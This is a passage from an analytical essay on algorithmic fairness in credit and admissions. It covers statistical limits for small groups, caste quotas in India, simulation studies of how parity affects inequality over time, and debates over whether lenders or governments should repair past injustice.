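Engineers who try to close every apparent gap can also do damage. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) introduces a training method that mainly penalises gaps too large for chance to explain easily. One test used German credit records, with 500 people in the training data split into 32 groups of about 16. Almost none of the gaps in true positive rates was statistically clear. The method's predictions were about as good as those of a model with no fairness penalty. A strong penalty without this safeguard against chance gaps raised the prediction error, measured by log loss, from about 0.53 to 0.69, the same as giving everyone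 a 50% chance. On datasets with clearer gaps, the method reduced them with less loss of accuracy than competing methods. But *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* acknowledges that the method will also tend to leave a real injustice uncorrected if the group is too small for the evidence to be clear.

### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that deciding what to do when the evidence is inconclusive is partly a moral choice. They object to how Kearns and colleagues weight each gap by the group's share of the population. If the limit on the weighted gap, γ, is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection, because even the largest possible gap multiplied by its share stays below the limit. Small groups often include the people who have suffered most from discrimination.

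The weighting can also discourage a firm from collecting data. Suppose a system is right about 80% of people overall but only 40% of a minority, and γ is 0.05. If the minority makes up 1% of the data, the weighted gap is 0.004 and the system passes. If the firm gathers more records and the minority's share rises to 20%, the gap becomes 0.08 and the same system fails.

Kearns and colleagues use the weighting because nobody could estimate the gaps reliably without it. Himmelreich and colleagues respond by accounting for the uncertainty when they judge whether a system performs well enough for every group. They offer two ways to do this. Until the data show otherwise, an optimist presumes that the system does perform well enough, and a pessimist presumes that it doesn't.

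Suppose a system is right about 80% of the 25 people in some group. Its true accuracy for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 93%. An optimistic test uses the top of this range, and a pessimistic test uses the bottom. With 2,500 people, the two figures would be about 81% and 79%. A lender that faces the pessimistic test therefore has a reason to gather more data on small groups, while the optimistic test may reward it for not doing so. Himmelreich and colleagues checked this concern about the optimistic test on 18 benchmark datasets and found that even the optimistic score tended to rise with more data. The pessimistic test seems better suited to loans and bail, although a lender with few minority applicants could fail it without having treated anyone badly.

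### Which attributes count

Himmelreich and colleagues illustrate the number of possible groups by combining three yes-or-no attributes (such as whether someone is white) with three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities, which produces the 2,592 groups mentioned above. They note that this list leaves out age, and it also leaves out wealth.

This omission is common but not universal. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) names class alongside race, gender, sexual orientation and disability. But Ferrara's main tests divide people by race, age and sex. The American Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects applicants whose income comes from public assistance, but it doesn't treat wealth as a protected characteristic. If Dina and Felix are the same sex and similar in age, an audit that adds sex and age to group membership still puts them in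 the same group, although employers excluded Dina's parents and Felix's parents are rich.

An auditor could also compare applicants by parental wealth, but would have to choose the criterion carefully. Equal approval rates for rich and poor would require a lender to ignore much of what predicts repayment. Equal opportunity is more reasonable, since it requires equal approval rates only among applicants who would repay. A lender that treats inherited savings as a sign of reliability might well fail that test for parental wealth while passing it for race and sex. Reed and Benn Michaels would still object that meeting the criterion leaves the difference in wealth untouched.

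### Caste quotas in India

Indians have argued for decades about whether to divide disadvantaged groups further, both by wealth and by caste. In *Indra Sawhney v Union of India* (1992), the Supreme Court upheld a 27% quota in central government jobs for the Other Backward Classes, a broad category of disadvantaged castes, on condition that the government exclude their better-off members, the "creamy layer". The government now excludes the children of senior officials, for example, and in 2017 it set an income limit of 800,000 rupees a year for others.

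Excluding rich families didn't spread the benefits evenly among castes. In 2018 a government commission led by the retired judge G. Rohini found that a quarter of the castes in the category had received 97% of the central jobs and university places it examined, and that 983 castes had received none. These figures count castes, not people, so they exaggerate the inequality if the successful castes are the largest.

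The Scheduled Castes, whose members Hindu society once treated as untouchable, have separate quotas. In 2004 the Supreme Court ruled that states couldn't subdivide them. A seven-judge bench overturned that ruling by six to one in *State of Punjab v Davinder Singh* on 1 August 2024. Punjab had given two of the most disadvantaged communities, the Balmikis and the Mazhabi Sikhs, first preference for half the places in its Scheduled Caste quota. The court held that states may favour some Scheduled Castes over others if they have data showing that those castes are inadequately represented, but can't reserve the whole quota for them. Justice Bela Trivedi dissented, arguing that only Parliament can alter the list of Scheduled Castes.

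Several states have acted on the ruling. Haryana subdivided its quota in November 2024, and Telangana and Andhra Pradesh followed in 2025. Telangana's law divides 59 castes into three groups.

| Group in Telangana | Castes | Share of the Scheduled Caste population | Share of the quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, the most disadvantaged | 15 | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| II | 18 | 62.7% | 60% |
| III | 26 | 34.0% | 33.3% |

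Small castes in group I no longer compete with much larger ones, but rich and poor families from the same caste still compete for the same places. Four judges in the 2024 case recommended excluding better-off members of the Scheduled Castes as well, because a senior official's child and a village labourer's child do not face the same obstacles. The recommendation was not binding because that question wasn't before the court. Within days, the central government said that the constitution does not provide for such an exclusion, and Telangana rejected a similar proposal from its own commission.

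Opponents of the exclusion point out that the quotas for Scheduled Castes respond to untouchability, and that money doesn't necessarily protect a Dalit family from contempt. If the better-off members are the most likely to meet the entry requirements, excluding them could also leave places empty. Whether to divide a group by wealth therefore depends on what the quota is for and what happens to the places the excluded people would have taken.

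### When finer groups would be enough

Checking finer groups would expose a lender that turns away every black woman, but it doesn't guarantee good treatment within each group. A bank clerk who decides by coin toss satisfies statistical parity, apart from chance variation, for every combination of race, sex, age and wealth. To find the problem, an auditor would need to compare the clerk's error rates with those of a better rule, or compare similar people directly.

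To check whether the groups were fine enough, an auditor would need to test them on applicants whose records the lender hadn't used to build its system. The auditor would start with race and sex, then add parental wealth, neighbourhood and other social positions that could plausibly affect people's chances. If, after each new division, the gaps among people equally able to repay were no larger than those between random groups of the same sizes, there would be little reason to divide further. The groups would also have to be large enough to reveal a serious gap. Detecting a ten-point gap in approval rates with reasonable reliability takes about 200 people per group, so 2,592 groups would require more than half a million applicants, even if all the groups were the same size.

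The lender that approves exactly the people who would repay could still pass such an audit, even though all 30 applicants from excluded families go without a loan. Researchers would have to follow these families over time to learn whether the applicants' children will be better placed to repay.

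## Whether equal rates close gaps over time

A lender's decisions this year partly determine who applies next year. Borrowers who repaid will have better credit records, borrowers who defaulted will have worse ones, and some people the lender refused won't apply again. Experiments on fixed datasets can't capture these effects, so researchers have built models in which each round of decisions changes the next round of applicants. Their findings conflict on whether parity narrows an inherited gap, largely because they make different assumptions about who applies and how a favourable decision affects applicants who only just qualify.

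### What a loan does to a credit score

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled a single round of lending. They assume that an approved applicant's credit score rises after repayment and falls after a default, while a refusal leaves it unchanged. They also assume that a loan has to be safer to be worthwhile for the lender than for the borrower, since the lender can lose the whole sum but earns only the interest. In their simulation, repaying adds 75 points and defaulting takes away 150. Someone who repays with probability p can therefore expect a change of

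75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

points, which is positive only if p is above two-thirds. A lender that earns 1 on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default needs p to be at least 80%.

Suppose about 30 of B's 100 applicants would repay, as before, but the lender knows only each person's probability. The table covers the 40 safest. Of the other 60, 20 have a 20% chance of repaying and 40 have no chance.

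| Applicants in B | Chance of repaying | Expected change in score if approved | Change in B's average score if the lender approves everyone down to this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest 10 | 90% | +52.5 | +5.25 |
| Next 10 | 70% | +7.5 | +6.0 |
| Next 10 | 60% | −15 | +4.5 |
| Next 10 | 40% | −60 | −1.5 |

Without a fairness requirement, the lender approves only the safest ten, and B's average score rises by 5.25 points. If A's approval rate is higher, statistical parity raises B's. At a common rate of 20%, B gains a little more than without parity. At 25% it gains the same amount, at 30% it gains less, and at 40% its average score falls. The average also doesn't show how much outcomes differ within B. At 40%, the ten safest borrowers still gain 52.5 points each on average, while the ten riskiest lose 60.

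Liu and colleagues proved that over-lending is more likely when the disadvantaged group is small. The lender then sets the common rate close to the one it prefers for the majority, because it loses little on bad loans to the smaller group and would lose a lot by turning away good borrowers in the larger one.

Equal opportunity can also backfire by reducing lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose B has 30 applicants with a 90% chance of repaying and 70 who will default, while A has 50 with a 90% chance and 50 with a 60% chance. The lender approves everyone with a 90% chance. This includes everyone in B who would repay, but only 45 of the 75 expected repayers in A, so the true positive rates are 100% and 60%. The cheapest way for the lender to equalise these rates is to refuse 12 of B's 30 good applicants. Liu and colleagues trace this kind of result to high inequality within the disadvantaged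 group.

They also applied their model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Statistical parity lowered the average score of black borrowers when a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, but not when the ratio was ten to one. At the higher ratio, the lender was stricter and had been refusing many black applicants who would have benefited from a loan, so it could approve more of them before the lending became harmful. Equal opportunity did not lower the average in either case.

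The 150-point loss and 75-point gain are assumptions, and the result depends on them. If a default lowered a borrower's score by only 75 points in the worked example, approving 40% of B would raise the group's average by 9 points, compared with 6 under the lender without a fairness requirement. Parity also looks better if being refused is itself harmful, or if the lender underestimates how many people in B would repay, because in both cases an unconstrained lender approves too few people in B.

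### Pulling one group down or the other up

Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018) model two groups over many rounds in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*. They assume that each person is either qualified or not, that the institution can tell which, and that it can approve as many people as it likes. The share of a group that is qualified in the next round depends on the current share and the group's own approval rates, and both groups would respond the same way to the same treatment.

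With 60 qualified applicants in A and 30 in B, a lender can reach statistical parity by approving 30 in each group, which turns away 30 good borrowers in A, or by approving 60 in each, which includes 30 people in B who would default. If the groups are the same size, cutting approvals in A is more profitable when a default costs more than a repaid loan earns. If A makes up 82% of applicants, as white people did in the credit score simulation, adding approvals in B is more profitable unless a default costs more than about 4.6 times what a repaid loan earns.

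The choice can greatly affect later outcomes. Suppose that without parity a group tends towards 70% qualified if it starts above 45%, because success encourages the next cohort, and towards 20% if it starts below. A will climb to 70% and B will sink to 20%. If the lender cuts approvals in A to match B's rate, fewer people in A find it worthwhile to become qualified, and A eventually sinks to 20% as well. Mouzannar and colleagues proved that this policy reliably produces equality, provided that people who are already qualified are at least as likely to be qualified in the next round as people who aren't. But it does so by levelling A down, and B is no better off because the lender treats it exactly as it would have without parity.

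Approving more people in B might lift it above 45% and on to 70%, if loans help unqualified borrowers become qualified. It might also leave fewer people in B qualified, if they stop making an effort because they expect to be approved anyway. Mouzannar and colleagues could not guarantee that this policy leads to equality, but they proved that if it does, the population ends up at least as well qualified as it would have been without parity.

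Parity can even prevent equality that would have come about without it. If both groups were heading for the same level, extra approvals in B could leave B stuck at a lower one. But if the extra approvals bring equality sooner, the lender can earn more in the long run than by maximising profit in each round. Critics and defenders of affirmative action have long argued about whether admitting less prepared students reduces the number who end up qualified. In this model, either side can be right, depending on how people respond.

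### Gaps between identical groups

Both of these models start with unequal groups. In *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026) asked whether gaps could appear between groups that start out identical and face the same fair rule. In their model, everyone is either a high type, likely to succeed, or a low type. A college has places for a fixed share of the population, less than half. People who attend become or remain high types with probability p. High types who don't attend stay high with a much smaller probability q, and low types who don't attend stay low. Each generation passes its types on to the next.

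A proof shows that only one admission rule without lotteries takes high types first, fills every place and satisfies equalised odds. If there are more high types than places, the college admits only high types and divides the places between the groups in proportion to each group's number of high types. If there are more places than high types, it admits every high type and divides the remaining places in proportion to each group's number of low types.

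Under this rule, inherited gaps fade on average. With places for 30% of the population, p at 90% and q at 40%, both groups tend towards 27% high types, whatever their starting shares. But if one group starts at 70% and the other at 10%, the equations imply that the expected gap takes 17 generations to fall below five percentage points. The gap lasts longer when college produces high types more reliably, because the leading group's graduates rarely lose their status.

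Gaps also reappear by chance. When the college can admit a tenth of the population and each group has only about ten members, the high types may all come from one group at some point within 100 generations. With 100 members in each group, the largest gap is typically about half as big. These chance gaps nearly vanish in large populations, so Pokharel and colleagues consider them more relevant to promotions and prestigious fellowships than to university admissions in general.

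A small change to the model makes the gaps permanent. In this version, people who miss out on college have a slightly better chance of becoming high types if their group is ahead, perhaps because successful members help others find jobs. With a bonus of three percentage points (and q = 0), the share of high types settles at about 35% in the leading group and 20% in the other. With a bonus of 15 points, the leading group takes every college place. In a richer simulation with a continuous scale of ability, a small bonus gave the leading group about 60% of places. Adding places reduced the effect but did not remove it, which gives some support to Green's idea of making less depend on each decision.

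Pokharel and colleagues don't test equal admission rates, but under their equations, giving each group half of the college places would shrink the gap between 35% and 20% to about two points within one generation. This is because the trailing group would get more places than it has high types, and the model assumes that college turns 90% of its students into high types, whatever they were before. In the model of Liu and colleagues, by contrast, approving people who are unlikely to succeed usually leaves them worse off, so equal rates can widen the gap.

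### When one group applies more

A lender can treat its applicants equally and still lend far more to one group, if that group applies more often. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) built a lending simulator to study this in *Simulating Eutopia*. It contains 12,000 men and 12,000 women, whose starting circumstances come from the Adult census data. Each person has a fixed risk of default, which the lender can't see. A repaid loan makes the borrower wealthier, while a default or a refusal leaves their wealth unchanged. Members of the wealthier group apply more often, and each approval encourages further applications from the same group for a while.

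Men start 13 units ahead in average wealth. A lender that approves every applicant satisfies statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds in every round. The gap still grows to 3,263, because men apply more, receive more loans and become wealthy enough to apply even more. A lender that knows everyone's true risk of default and approves only profitable loans ends with a gap of 1,517.

Palit and colleagues then trained lenders by trial and error to pursue profit together with various fairness aims. The results below are averages of ten runs using a learning method that accounts for how applicants respond to decisions.

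| Lender's aim | Final wealth gap | Profit (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Profit alone | 1,181 | 7.50 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal approval rates among creditworthy applicants | 1,087 | 7.44 |
| Profit, with a reward for raising the lower of those two rates | 208 | 6.71 |
| Profit, with a fixed penalty for unequal wealth | 46.5 | 4.91 |
| Profit, with a self-adjusting penalty for unequal wealth | 71.9 | 1.30 |

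Penalising unequal approval rates among creditworthy applicants barely changed the wealth gap. It fell from 1,181 to 1,087, a small drop compared with the variation between runs. The lender equalised these rates early on, after which the penalty had little effect and the lender went back to pursuing profit. Men ended up making four times as many applications as women and receiving four times as many loans per person.

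Penalising the lender for the wealth gap itself nearly closed the gap, but the cost in profit is uncertain. Palit and colleagues emphasise the version with a fixed penalty, in which the lender gave up about a third of the maximum profit. The other lenders in the table with a fairness aim used penalties or rewards that adjusted automatically during the simulation. When the wealth penalty also adjusted automatically, the lender gave up 83% of the maximum profit, and the gap varied much more between runs.

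The average gap of 208 also understates the inequality in individual runs, because some left men well ahead and others left women well ahead, and these gaps partly cancel out. Aims concerned with wealth do not always produce equality either. When the researchers rewarded a lender for raising the poorer group's average wealth, women ended about 3,080 units ahead of men.

Loans were unevenly spread within each group as well. Under the three aims based on approval rates among creditworthy applicants, 15% to 26% of each group never received a loan, while other members borrowed repeatedly. The lender whose average gap was 208 left out about a quarter of the men and a sixth of the women. The lender penalised for unequal wealth gave almost everyone a loan at some point. Women also gradually stopped applying. With the penalty for unequal approval rates, the share of women who received a loan in each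 period peaked at 5% to 7% and then fell to 1.8%.

Lending to almost everyone may not be good outside the simulator. In the simulator, defaulting never makes a borrower poorer, so a loan can only help the person who gets it, and the harm at the centre of Liu and colleagues' model can't occur. Palit and colleagues also chose how strongly approvals encourage new applications, instead of estimating it from real behaviour. Their results are good evidence that treating applicants equally needn't lead to equal wealth, but weak evidence about how large the gap would be for a real bank.

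### After a refusal

Women in the simulator stop applying because their group is poorer and receives fewer approvals. Real applicants may also give up because they would have to change too much to be approved. In *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026) calculate which feasible changes, such as a higher income or a lower debt ratio, would get each refused applicant approved with the least effort. If one applicant needs another $200 of income and an otherwise similar one needs $400, the second needs more effort to be approved. When such differences follow group membership, Fang and colleagues call the result "masked inequality".

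Parity criteria don't measure how far refused applicants fall short, so they can miss a difference between groups in the effort those applicants need to get approved. For example, a lender could approve 45 of 100 applicants in each of two groups, A and B, with most of A's refusals narrowly below the cut-off and most of B's far below it. Using mortgage data, Fang and colleagues found that refused women needed more effort than refused men to get approved, even when the lender's model satisfied standard parity criteria.

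They then trained models with a penalty for unequal effort. When they treated each change as independent of the others, the penalty cut the gap in effort by more than half, with only modest changes in prediction quality. When they allowed for knock-on effects, such as a higher income reducing the debt ratio, the penalty cut the gap by more than 90%, but prediction quality fell further and the lender's expected losses rose. In both versions the lender's risk-adjusted return fell but stayed positive. The gap in effort is calculated from the lender's model, so we can't use it to work out how many more women would reapply and succeed if it were smaller.

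Unequal treatment can also last because nobody tests the belief behind it. Fish and Stark (2022), in *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair*, describe a hiring market in which a firm offers a candidate low wages because it believes other firms would do the same. The candidate is as productive as those whom firms treat better, and the firm doesn't dislike the candidate. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. Everyone does what seems best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens. But the beliefs may be wrong about what would follow from an offer that nobody makes, and any such mistake goes undiscovered.

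Fish and Stark show that such an equilibrium can satisfy statistical parity, equalised odds and individual fairness. It can also satisfy a causal criterion, which requires that a person would have received the same decision had they belonged to a different group. They conclude that fairness research should pay more attention to unequal relations between people, such as the firm's power over the candidate. They show that such discrimination is possible, but not how common it is. Their result also depends on firms never experimenting. A single employer that offered a higher wage might discover its mistake, and rivals could learn from it.

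### Investing in borrowers

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, are more optimistic about closing gaps cheaply. They start from the model of Liu and colleagues but require the groups' average scores, rather than their approval rates, to end up close together. Doing this in one round can cost the lender nearly all of its profit, even when the two groups have nearly the same distribution of scores. But they prove that a patient lender can eliminate the gap over many rounds at a low cost.

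It does this by lending to people whom a loan would help on average, even if it loses money on them at first. In the worked example, those are the ten applicants in B with a 70% chance of repaying. Each gains 7.5 points on average, while the lender loses an average of 0.5 per loan (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4). As their scores rise, the applicants become profitable customers.

This strategy works only if borrowers whose scores rise also become more likely to repay, as Jabbari and Wang assume. In Palit and colleagues' simulator, each person's risk of default is fixed, so lending cannot make anyone a safer borrower. That may be one reason why closing the gap there was so expensive. A real lender might also help a borrower build a good record and then lose the next loan to a competitor.

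### What data would decide the matter

A loan may leave a risky borrower worse off, unchanged or better off, depending on which of these models is right. Existing data do little to settle the question. Palit and colleagues point out that standard credit datasets are snapshots taken under one approval policy, with no record of how people respond to a different one. They also consider it indefensible to test a policy on real applicants when researchers expect the policy to harm those applicants.

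Some gaps have closed in practice. Mouzannar and colleagues cite US census figures showing that 13% of men and 8% of women aged 25 or over had a bachelor's degree in 1967, compared with 32% and 33% in 2015. They mention Title IX, a 1972 law against sex discrimination in education, as one reported reason. But Title IX removed barriers without requiring colleges to admit men and women at equal rates, and much else changed for women over those decades.

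Lenders' own records can be actively misleading. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, explain why. If a lender checks equal opportunity using only the people whose repayment it can observe, it will always find perfect equality, because everyone in that sample had, by definition, been approved. Filling in the missing outcomes with predictions can also distort the result. For the gap in repayment ability between two groups,

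measured gap = true gap + (A's refusal rate × A's prediction error) − (B's refusal rate × B's prediction error)

where the error is how far the lender overestimates repayment among the people it refused. Suppose 60% of A and 30% of B would repay, and the lender refuses 70% of B and overestimates repayment among them by 20 percentage points. If its predictions for A are correct, it will measure a gap of 16 points instead of 30. A lender that tracked this figure from year to year could report progress simply because its predictions had become worse.

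Valdrighi and colleagues developed a learning method that limits this error, partly by encouraging the lender to approve some people it is unsure about. In partly simulated tests, it did about as well as a method given everyone's true outcome.

Three kinds of evidence would help most:

- **The effect of a marginal loan.** Researchers could compare applicants just above a lender's cut-off with those just below it, and follow both for perhaps ten years. They would record savings, housing and defaults as well as credit scores, separately for each group. If people in B who narrowly got a loan did no better than those who narrowly missed one, approving applicants even further down would be unlikely to help.
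- **The effect of a refusal.** The same comparison could show whether refused applicants try again, if credit bureaus shared records of applications to other lenders. Researchers would also need to check whether a refusal discourages relatives and neighbours, since both the simulator and the college model depend on effects that spread through a group.
- **The effect of parity itself.** If regulators introduced a parity requirement in some regions a few years before others, researchers could compare how the wealth gap changed in each. They would have to include people who never applied for a loan, because a comparison of applicants would miss anyone who had given up.

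When a lender moves towards parity, its decisions often change for people just below the cut-off, so the first comparison would be the most useful place to start. It also requires only access to the lender's records and permission to follow the people in them, without any change in the lender's policy.

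## Whether a decision system is the right place to repair past injustice

Even if research showed that people in B who narrowly miss a loan would do well with one, it wouldn't settle who should bear the risk of lending to them. The lender could relax its standards, or a government could leave those standards in place and pay for grants or schools. Some writers want decision systems to do part of the repair, while others think this gives the job to the wrong institution.

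### Repair inside the decision

In *Algorithmic Reparation*, Davis, Williams and Yang (2021) want designers to stop aiming for fairness and instead steer resources towards people who have long gone without them. They think nobody can build a neutral system in an unequal society, because any system's decisions will preserve, widen or narrow existing inequalities.

*Algorithmic Reparation* discusses a recruitment tool that Amazon developed in 2014. The tool ignored applicants' sex, but it learned from ten years of company records, mostly of men, and so it marked down applicants who had attended a women's college. Amazon tried to correct the tool and eventually abandoned it. Davis and colleagues would have added weight to applications from women, trans and non-binary people, with further adjustments for race, age and disability. If a firm can't make a hiring system reparative, they would rather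 it didn't use one. The paper also suggests requiring a higher risk score before a court treats a black defendant as likely to reoffend. *The Injustice of Fairness* (Davis and Williams, 2026) makes the case for repair at book length.

Who benefits depends on whom the system makes decisions about. Many defendants are poor, so leniency towards black defendants would reach some of the worst-off black people. Most of Amazon's applicants for technical jobs already have the necessary education, so giving extra weight to women's applications would do little for women who never had the chance to get that education.

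Lending raises the same problem. A lower cut-off for everyone in group B would help Felix as much as Dina, although Felix was merely careless and employers excluded Dina's parents. It would not help Greta, a fraud victim's daughter, because she is in group A.

### Group membership as a tool against hierarchy

American lawyers distinguish two principles against discrimination, and *Algorithmic Fairness From the Perspective of Legal Anti-discrimination Principles* (Keswani and Celis, 2024) applies them to algorithms. Under anti-classification, a decision-maker should ignore traits such as race and sex. Under anti-subordination, a policy is wrong if it helps keep a group in an inferior position. Anti-subordination permits using race to undo a racial hierarchy, and it can also count against using a tool at all if the tool would entrench the hierarchy. Keswani and Celis argue that most fairness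 methods follow anti-classification and share its weaknesses.

A university that adopted anti-subordination would consider race openly, and a lender might run a special programme for members of B. Texas and California have instead tried to diversify their universities indirectly, by guaranteeing representation to every region of the state. Keswani and Celis doubt that this works well. They cite a study by Bleemer of California's switch from race-based to regional preferences, after which minority students earned fewer degrees and lower wages. These losses suggest that the regional policy failed to make up for what minority students lost when race-based preferences ended, but they don't show that it did harm, because the state ended one policy as it began the other. Keswani and Celis also cite simulations in which preferences based on social and economic status raised minority enrolment less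 than preferences based on race.

Enrolment figures don't show whether the minority students who got in were poor. Anti-subordination doesn't require a university to choose the poorest, and may even give a reason to help better-off members of a group. Davis and colleagues expect that when more women hold senior technical jobs, other women will find such careers more plausible and easier to enter. If so, promoting a woman from a rich family could eventually help women from poor ones. Reed and Benn Michaels would point out that most poor women will never compete for those jobs.

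### Measuring places as well as people

Tang, London and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* that researchers should also look at the conditions people live in. A social determinant, as they define it, is a condition that people share because they live in the same neighbourhood or depend on the same institution, and that varies from place to place largely because of social forces such as public investment. School funding per pupil is one example. A postcode is only a label for an area, and a government can't improve a label the way it can improve the area's schools.

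Such measures show differences that are hidden when people are grouped only by race and sex. In California, African American women had a median income of $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle ones and $18,800 in the most deprived. Part of this pattern is expected, because the deprivation index ranks areas by social and economic disadvantage, and people with more money can afford to live in better areas. Stronger evidence comes from one American hospital network, where white women in poor areas had their first breast cancer screening on average more than three years later than white women in rich areas, although the network's guidelines were the same everywhere.

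A lender using these measures would compare approval rates across more and less deprived areas, and a university would compare admission rates. Tang and colleagues want this auditing to come before any correction, because a correction based on race alone can create new injustices. They illustrate this with a model of university admissions in which preparation depends only on whether an applicant comes from a rich or a poor region, and a larger share of the minority than of the majority lives in the poor region.

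Suppose 1,000 people apply for 200 places, and the university reserves 60 places for the minority because it makes up 30% of applicants. In the rich region, 30% of applicants score at least 70 and 25% score at least 80. In the poor region, the figures are 15% and 7.5%.

| | Minority, poor region | Minority, rich region | Majority, poor region | Majority, rich region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
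| Score needed | 70 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Admitted | 30 | 30 | 15 | 125 |

Half of the reserved places go to the third of minority applicants who live in the rich region. Majority applicants from the poor region went to worse schools than these minority applicants, yet need ten more points to get a place.

Tang and colleagues also claim that a quota is less likely to impose this burden when the inequality between regions is more severe. Their theorem supports this only weakly. It gives a condition that must hold for the university to avoid imposing the burden, and a larger regional gap makes that condition easier to meet, but meeting it isn't enough. In the example above, the condition holds comfortably and poor majority applicants still face the higher cut-off. If a university uses one cut-off for each group and reserves at least a proportional share of places for the minority, the majority's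 cut-off can never be lower than the minority's, however large the regional gap.

Reserving places by area would help applicants of both groups in the poor region. But it would miss poor people in rich areas and help rich people in poor ones. The areas in the California data each have at least 100,000 residents, so there can be a great deal of inequality within them.

### What it would cost to turn refusals into approvals

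A government could also pay for the repair and leave the lender's rule unchanged. In *Beyond Fairness*, Lohia and colleagues (2022) estimated what this would cost for black Americans who apply for mortgages. They trained a model on lending decisions from 2020. For each black applicant the model refused a prime loan, they then calculated how much money the applicant would need for a larger down payment or for monthly debt payments.

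For conventional mortgages, the model refused 41,830 black applicants. Help, mostly with down payments or debts, would have reversed 39,028 of those refusals. Down payment help would cost $891 million, or $41,256 for the average recipient, which implies about 21,600 recipients. Nearly all the rest of the 39,028 would need help with debts instead, averaging $205 a month.

So and colleagues used the same method to assess a real housing programme in Evanston, a city near Chicago. The programme offered $25,000 for housing to black residents who had lived there between 1919 and 1968, and to their descendants. Of 1,843 black applicants in the surrounding county whom the model rejected for a conventional loan, only 500 would have been approved with a $25,000 down payment grant.

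Evanston's rule comes closer than a lower cut-off to identifying people affected by a particular injustice. But a grant for buying a home mostly reaches people who are already close to buying one. The estimates leave out everyone who never applied, which is why So and colleagues call them a minimum. The data also contained no credit scores, so a real lender might still refuse some of the applicants the model approves. The grants would not protect anyone who later lost a job and fell behind on payments.

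### Taxes, schools and law

Rawls gave an influential reason for assigning repair to public institutions. He held that principles of justice apply first to the basic structure of society, which includes its constitution, markets, property law and taxes. Even if each hire and loan is fair by itself, their combined effects over generations can leave some people with far less wealth and bargaining power than others. No single employer or lender can foresee or prevent this. He therefore wanted institutions such as inheritance taxes to correct it, so that firms and individuals could pursue their own aims within fair rules.

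This division of labour has practical advantages. A tax authority can consider people's whole incomes and raise money from those who can best afford it. Public spending can reach families who would never apply for a loan. The lender sees only 200 applicants, and if it has a fixed sum to lend, each extra approval in B means refusing another applicant, who may well be someone like Greta.

But Rawls was describing a society whose institutions do their part, and in the lending example they have failed to, perhaps for decades. If the lender leaves repair to the legislature and the legislature does nothing, Dina's family receives nothing.

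A lender can also help without changing whom it approves. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) recommends more mortgage forbearance, which lets borrowers reduce or pause payments during a financial crisis. A default then does less damage, and the damage from defaults is the main reason equal approval rates backfire in Liu and colleagues' model. The 2024 paper also proposes increasing the supply of affordable housing, which only governments and builders can do.

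### Fair parts and unfair wholes

Rawls worried that separately fair decisions can add up to an unfair result. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) studied a similar problem mathematically, examining what happens when several fair systems operate side by side.

Suppose two lenders each approve 75% of the creditworthy applicants in each of two groups. In one group, each of these applicants has a 75% chance of approval. In the other, half have a 50% chance and half are certain to be approved. All of these applicants apply to both lenders, which decide independently.

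| | Approved by each lender | Approved by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a 75% chance | 75% | 93.75% |
| Half have a 50% chance, half 100% | 75% | 87.5% |

Each lender satisfies equal opportunity, but the second group has less access to credit. The gap comes from inequality within that group, since a second application doesn't help people who were already certain of approval. Dwork and Ilvento regard this case as something of a technicality, because applying twice brings everyone's chances closer together.

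Their advertising example is harder to dismiss. An employer tries to show a job advertisement to equal shares of qualified women and men, but a shop selling household goods outbids it for new mothers' attention. The employer notices that too few women see its advertisement and bids more for women in general. This restores parity between the sexes by reaching more women without young children, but new mothers still don't see the advertisement. The employer may be unable to detect the problem, because it often can't lawfully collect data on who is a parent.

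Dwork and Ilvento proved that for almost any two competing tasks, there are systems that each treat similar people similarly on their own but not when they compete, whatever rule settles the competition. The advertising platform could prevent this, but neither advertiser could do so alone. The platform would first choose at random which kind of advertisement to show, then run only that advertiser's system.

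The theorem is a reason not to judge a society by inspecting its lenders one at a time. It gives less support to leaving repair to others, because Dwork and Ilvento also show that components that look unfair in isolation can form a fair system. A preference for B at one lender might therefore offset a disadvantage elsewhere. But someone would have to coordinate these preferences, or several lenders might correct for the same disadvantage while other disadvantages went uncorrected.

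### Repairing wrongs that others did

The lender did not exclude any applicant's parents from jobs, so it may seem to have no standing to make amends for the employers who did. It would also be deciding whose history counts, and other applicants, who never chose it to make that decision, might be worse off as a result.

In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) take this objection seriously. Relying on American cases about government contracts, they would have an organisation correct only for past bias that evidence can trace to that organisation. For example, a court system could adjust a risk score for its own unequal treatment of men and women. Ho and Xiang admit that this would leave many wrongs without a remedy, because responsibility is often hard to trace. If an agency trains a hiring system on a technology company's records, it is unclear whether the agency is responsible for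 the company's bias. Under their approach, the lender would owe Dina no correction for what the employers did.

Davis and colleagues reject the demand for an identifiable culprit, because structural injustice may have none. Young also thought blame was often the wrong response to structural injustice. But as Davis and colleagues acknowledge, she doubted that reparation was the right response either.

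Lin and Chen (2022) develop Young's alternative in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*. People are usually liable for a harm only if they knew what they were doing and had enough control over it. Young proposed a second, forward-looking kind of responsibility that doesn't depend on fault. Everyone whose ordinary actions help to sustain an unjust structure shares a responsibility to change it, and they can meet it only by acting together. The lender relies on incomes and credit records that exclusion has shaped, so it shares this responsibility even if it excluded nobody itself.

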